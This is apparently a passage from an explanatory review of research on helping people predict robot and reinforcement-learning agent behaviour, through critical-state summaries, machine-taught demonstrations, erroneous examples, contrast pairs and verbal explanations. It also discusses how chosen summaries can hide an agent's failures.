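importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

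If the delivery robot is on dry pavement, six steps from the door, moving forward is worth 26 − 6 = 20 points. A move in the wrong direction wastes two steps and is worth 18, so the importance is 2. At the top of a flight of stairs, the best move is still worth 20 but rolling over the edge is worth −50, so the importance is 70. The program runs the robot many times in simulation and saves a short clip around each of the most important states.

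Amir and Amir tested this on three programs that had practised Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The programs that had practised longer scored higher. Forty people saw clips of two programs at a time and chose one to play for them, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better program were 2.4 times as high with clips of important moments as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled viewers, apparently because the best program took more risks early on and people thought it was reckless.

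The most important moments can all look alike, so Amir and Amir also tried a version that replaces a clip only with a more important clip of the same kind. In a second experiment with 48 people, this helped participants make the hardest choice, which was between the two weaker players. They often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest player.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, applied a similar score to two neural networks that drove a simulated car on a motorway. The networks crashed about equally often, but the one trained for less time failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw both networks in either ten critical moments, ten random moments or one minute of continuous driving, then said whether they would take control in a set of traffic situations. Only those who had seen the critical moments were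 significantly more willing to take over from the less trained network. They also gave it lower trust ratings, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Both experiments tested whether people could tell a better system from a worse one, but predicting what a particular system will do requires more than that.

### Choosing the next street

Machine teaching is a method for choosing examples using a model of how the learner draws conclusions. Lee, Admoni and Simmons, who built the mud grid, assume that people infer the robot's reward function and keep in mind every version of it that fits what they have seen. On that assumption, the best next demonstration rules out the most remaining wrong versions.

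Suppose the neighbour has seen the robot take two extra steps to avoid one muddy square. They know the penalty for mud is at least 2 points, and let's say they think any value from 2 to 10 is equally likely. The true value is 3. The program now has to choose a street to show them.

It first samples penalties the neighbour might have in mind, such as 3, 5, 7 and 9 points. For each street, it works out the route each penalty would produce, which is the route a neighbour who believed in that penalty would expect. It compares these routes with the robot's real one and turns every disagreement into a limit on the penalty. Then it picks the street whose limits rule out the most penalties.

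| Next street | What the robot does | Penalties ruled out | Share of the 2–10 range removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One muddy square, two extra steps to go round | goes round | none | 0% |
| One muddy square, eight extra steps | drives through | above 8 | 25% |
| One muddy square, six extra steps | drives through | above 6 | 50% |
| One muddy square, four extra steps | drives through | above 4 | 75% |
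| Three muddy squares, eight extra steps | goes round | below 2.67 | 8% |

The program picks the street with four extra steps. A neighbour who guessed a penalty of 5, 7 or 9 points expects a detour there but sees the robot drive through. The remaining range is 2 to 4, and the program repeats the calculation. The street with three muddy squares now removes a third of that range. Another street with three muddy squares and ten extra steps, where the robot drives through, also removes a third of it. After both, the penalty must lie between 2.67 and 3.33, and the neighbour has seen only four demonstrations.

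This example is simpler than the experiments, in which the robot also gains 3.5 points for recharging its battery. There, the program must track combinations of values instead of a single range, but it chooses in the same way.

Amir and Amir's method would leave out the lane that started this lesson. Going round is worth 18 points there, driving through the mud 17, and backing away 16, so the importance is 2, the same as on dry pavement. The robot's choice matters little on the lane, but it reveals the penalty for mud. A clip at the top of the stairs shows the robot avoiding a fall, which almost any reward function would predict. That clip helps someone decide whether to let the robot near stairs, while a clip of the lane helps someone predict its route.

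### How much better do people predict?

People don't rule out reward functions as cleanly as the program does. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a simulated self-driving car that weighed its distance from another car against things like speed and smoothness. When the program assumed that people reason perfectly, it chose just one of 21,216 traffic situations, because the car's exact path there was consistent with only one of the reward functions under consideration. People who saw that example then had to pick the car's path from four options in new situations. They seemed to do worse than people who had seen eight random drives.

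The program did better when it assumed that people reject a reward function only if it predicts a path that looks clearly different from the one they saw. Even then, its advantage over random drives could have been due to chance. The participants' mistakes showed why. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, predicted the merge behind worse than people who had seen no merging at all. They seemed to conclude that the car always cut in. How well people did barely correlated with the number of examples they had seen (0.03), but correlated strongly with whether those examples covered the strategy being tested (0.83). When the program had to include every strategy, people predicted better than those who had seen random drives, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

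In the 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues, choosing demonstrations based on what the learner was likely to expect improved people's predictions on hard grids but worsened them on easy ones. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, suspect that the lessons advanced before people had grasped the basics. They therefore added tests in which the learner, after a few demonstrations, predicts the robot's path on a new grid. If the answer is wrong, the learner sees the right path, then another demonstration aimed at the mistake, then another test. The program keeps a large set of possible reward functions as guesses about what the learner believes, and gives more weight to those that fit the learner's answers.

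The researchers recruited 206 people and divided them into three groups. One saw only demonstrations, one also took tests and saw the right answers, and one received the full treatment. All three had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. The researchers then measured how many points each person's predicted path fell short of the robot's real one on six new grids. The average shortfall was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full treatment, which is 43% lower than with demonstrations alone. Most of that reduction came from the harder of two tasks.

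Participants didn't notice the improvement; the three groups rated their understanding about equally. On the harder task, people who took tests without follow-up teaching found the lessons less usable than people who took no tests did, and several of them asked for more demonstrations. Presumably they were frustrated to learn that they were wrong and then get no help.

### Correcting a robot's mistakes

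All of these lessons show the robot behaving as it should. Mathematics teachers sometimes ask pupils to find the error in a wrong answer instead. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis supervised by Admoni, Narayan (2025) tried this with robots and also asked learners to explain their reasoning, another classroom method. In schools, the benefit of studying wrong answers tends to appear in later tests rather than immediately, so Narayan tested people right after the lesson and again 24 to 36 hours later.

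Thirty-nine people learned about two robots. One was a taxi that delivered a package on a grid of four squares by three, paying for each action and for mud and gaining from recharge stations. The other crossed a grid of six by five and could pick up a skateboard, which made each move cheaper. Coloured shapes stood in for the mud and the recharge stations, so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about real ones. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and practised on the same new grids, but the practice took three forms:

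- 14 people drew the path they expected the robot to take
- 13 drew the path and explained their reasoning in writing
- 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then drew the right one and explained that

The wrong paths were the most common mistakes people had made in earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues. One cut through mud, which would make sense only if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two steps. Anyone who answered a practice question wrongly saw the correct path next to their own.

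The form of practice made no significant difference to people's predictions on either test. Thirty people came back for the second test. The group that had only drawn paths got fewer answers right than on the first test, while the other two groups got more right. The group that had explained their reasoning also gained the most points. Narayan concludes that explaining and correcting errors seem to help people remember a policy, but with so few people, differences this large would often arise by chance. Five of the 13 who explained their reasoning didn't come back, compared with two from each of the other groups, so the eight who did may have been unusually keen. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40.

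The written explanations are more informative. The 25 people who had to write them produced 363. Two coders sorted these into types and agreed on 78% of those they had both read. Fifteen of the 25 people mostly reasoned about rewards and penalties. One of them decided that a green shape was too far out of the way, "so it is not worth it". Four mostly restated the task, three mostly said how confident or confused they were, and two mostly copied earlier demonstrations ("I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously"). The last person fitted none of these types.

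The 15 people who reasoned from costs and rewards predicted the robots best on both tests, apart from the one person whose reasoning couldn't be classified, who did about as well or better. This agrees with what Lage and colleagues found on their grid of coloured tiles, but neither study assigned people a way of reasoning. The lessons also favoured this group, because the program that produced them chose demonstrations for learners who infer rewards, not for people who copy examples.

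### Why some policies stay hard to learn

Narayan describes a limit on how well people learn subtle policies, which earlier teaching methods had not overcome. The skateboard example shows what makes a policy subtle. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step on foot, half a point for each step on the skateboard, and 1 point for picking the skateboard up. The goal is six steps away and the skateboard is one step in the opposite direction. Fetching the skateboard loses 1 + 1 + 3.5 = 5.5 points, against 6 for walking, so the robot fetches it. If the skateboard is two steps away, the total is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 and the robot walks. Even a person who knows the exact rewards has to add up both distances correctly to predict what the robot will do.

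In the experiment by Lee, Simmons and Admoni, participants given the full treatment still had an average shortfall of 0.33 on the skateboard task, well above the 0.18 average on the delivery task across all three kinds of teaching. Narayan had suggested that the ceiling exists because people see only correct behaviour, but correcting wrong paths did not raise it in a study of this size. Better examples can correct someone's idea of the robot's objective, but they may do little for a person who already understands it and gets the arithmetic wrong.

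### Teaching by contrast

Serena Booth and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022) that researchers should use the psychology of how people learn concepts when they choose robot behaviours to show people. One theory they recommend is the variation theory of learning, which Ference Marton and others developed from classroom studies. According to this theory, people notice a feature when it changes while everything else stays the same.

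By this standard, the lane and the yard are a poor pair of examples. The yard has a longer detour but is also wider, and the neighbour may well think the width matters. A better pair would be the same lane twice, first with a detour of two steps and then with one of four. Both pairs put the same limits on the penalty, so a program that compares them only by those limits would rate them equally.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that people who watched a robot's unnatural reaches still predicted fewer than half of them. In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues tested contrast on a robot arm that moved unnaturally, turning one joint at a time, starting at the wrist. As in the earlier study, people had to pick the robot's real movement from three videos. The other two showed a natural reach and a reach that started at the shoulder.

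Of the 58 people in the study, 18 received no teaching, 19 watched 14 videos of correct reaches, and 21 watched seven pairs of videos. Each pair showed a wrist-first and a shoulder-first reach to the same place, with the correct one marked.

| Teaching | All positions | Positions seen in the lesson | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| Correct reaches only | 52% | 57% | 50% |
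| Pairs | 70% | 66% | 72% |

People without teaching nearly always chose the natural reach. The advantage of pairs over correct reaches was not statistically significant overall, but it was in new positions. The advantage matters most there, because Dragan and Srinivasa's participants had not improved at all in new positions.

The result is promising but weaker than it looks. The statistical test seems to count each person twice, which would make the result appear more certain than it is. The people who saw pairs had also watched the shoulder-first reach, marked as wrong, before it appeared as one of the wrong answers in the test. They may have learned to reject that style of video without learning much more about how the arm moves. A test with a wrong answer that nobody had seen before would show whether they had learned more than that.

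### Explaining in words

A sentence can convey what would take several rollouts to show, for example "it will go two steps out of its way to avoid a muddy square, but not four". It can also describe things that nobody can see, such as a weak battery. But the listener still has to work out what it implies about the robot's behaviour. Lee and colleagues think that people find it hard to derive a robot's behaviour from a list of numerical rewards, and cite a study suggesting that people understand a policy better when they see demonstrations along with the numbers.

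The robot also has to choose what to explain, because a full description of how it works would be too long. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, describes a method called model reconciliation, in which the robot compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the person's model and explains only differences between the two. The robot searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan look like the best one to the person.

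Suppose the delivery robot has a heavy parcel and takes a four-step detour round one muddy square. This surprises the neighbour, who has correctly learned that the robot normally loses 3 points for crossing mud. They expected it to take the direct route, which would lose 6 + 3 = 9 points, against 10 for the detour. Their model of the robot is missing three facts: it loses 6 points for crossing mud with a heavy parcel, it can't open gates, and it recharges at the corner shop. The first fact alone brings the direct route to 12 points and makes the detour the better choice, so the robot explains only that.

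The explanation is short because it covers only one plan. The neighbour still doesn't know about the gate, and will be wrong the first time a route depends on it. An explanation that clears up one surprise may therefore do little to help people predict what the robot does later. To prevent surprises, a robot would have to explain differences that haven't mattered yet, and guess which of them will. It may also explain something the person already knows if its estimate of their model is wrong.

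Experiments on such explanations have rarely tested whether people can predict a robot's behaviour. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment in which people received explanations of this kind and then judged whether a plan was the best one or just good enough, which is easier than predicting a plan they haven't seen. In another study, people rated how helpful, sociable and intelligent a robot was when it explained its rewards. The paper found no study that had compared a broad range of ways to explain rewards.

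Explanations have often done little to improve people's predictions in studies that measured them. None of the notices about what Pepper could see, the descriptions of how robots had failed or the class for Volvo's drivers clearly improved predictions overall. The tasks were very different, so these results may not share a cause. But in each case people were given a fact and left to apply it, whereas in the lessons that most clearly improved predictions, people practised predicting and were then corrected.

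### What a chosen set can hide

Whoever chooses the examples can hide the robot's failures, and a manufacturer could do this on purpose. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts make of players, which they acknowledge often show only successes. They intend their own summaries to show failures too.

But a program can hide failures without anyone intending it, because it chooses clips using the robot's own estimates of what matters. Suppose the delivery robot has never learned that a high kerb can tip it over. Its Q-values for driving off the kerb and for stopping are then nearly equal, so the importance is close to zero and the viewer sees no clip of the kerb. The method leaves out the most dangerous gap in the robot's knowledge. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clips chosen this way as representative of an agent's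 best performance. The kerb example shows how that can happen, though it isn't always so, since the Pac-Man clips included one of a player being caught.

Huang and colleagues hoped that viewers would notice when a kind of critical moment was missing. If a self-driving car's critical moments include no red lights, for example, a careful viewer might conclude that the car doesn't know red lights matter. They tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. People who saw the program make a wrong move trusted it much less. People who saw a set missing one kind of critical moment trusted it as much as people who saw a complete set, although they were perhaps slightly more inclined to take control. Pong is simple, and participants may have assumed that a program that could return one ball could return another. Viewers of a less familiar task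 would be even less likely to notice a gap.

Viewers may also be unaware of how little they have seen. In one of the Pac-Man comparisons, people chose better with important clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it omits.

A chosen set can also make a robot look worse than it is. Suppose the robot reaches the top of a staircase on one delivery in 200 and falls half the time. A summary made up of clips from the stairs would show it falling in about half of them, though it falls on only one delivery in 400. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how often each situation comes up.

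Other remedies change which situations the program considers. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgements of several agents, so that an agent that knows about kerbs can flag them for one that doesn't. Some methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) create situations unlike those in training and show what the agent does in them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can look alike if they behave similarly in the most important moments, and proposes showing people where the two disagree. A shopkeeper whose delivery robot has just been updated could use such a summary to find the lanes where the new version now fails before it loses parcels there.

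### From grids to learned robots

The largest measured gains in prediction come from studies using small grids, a simple driving simulator and one robot arm that moved in an artificial way. Machine teaching worked there because the researchers knew the robot's reward function and people were told, or could easily see, which features it depended on. In the experiment by Lee, Simmons and Admoni, participants learned at the start which features mattered and had to infer only how much each one mattered. Someone watching a real robot also has to work out which features matter, and Lage and colleagues' participants often picked the wrong ones.

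Robots that learn by imitating people may have no reward function to teach. A program could invent one that roughly fits the robot's behaviour and choose examples to teach it, but the neighbour would then learn the approximation, including its mistakes, and good teaching would make them more confident in it.

Choosing critical moments transfers more easily, because the program needs only the robot's Q-values or action probabilities. Huang and colleagues' second method looks for states where the robot strongly prefers a few actions. They limit it to robots trained to act as randomly as possible wherever the choice doesn't matter. A robot that imitates people has no such training, so it may strongly prefer to go straight on an empty road simply because every demonstrator did. The program would then mistake an ordinary stretch of road for a critical moment.

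Anyone who can run the robot twice can make a controlled contrast, without a reward function or Q-values. If a delivery robot goes round a puddle in the morning and drives through the same puddle in the evening, a neighbour who saw the two runs side by side would learn that the light matters. Whoever makes the contrast would first have to suspect the light, though, and a robot that works from camera images could be responding to any of thousands of other details.
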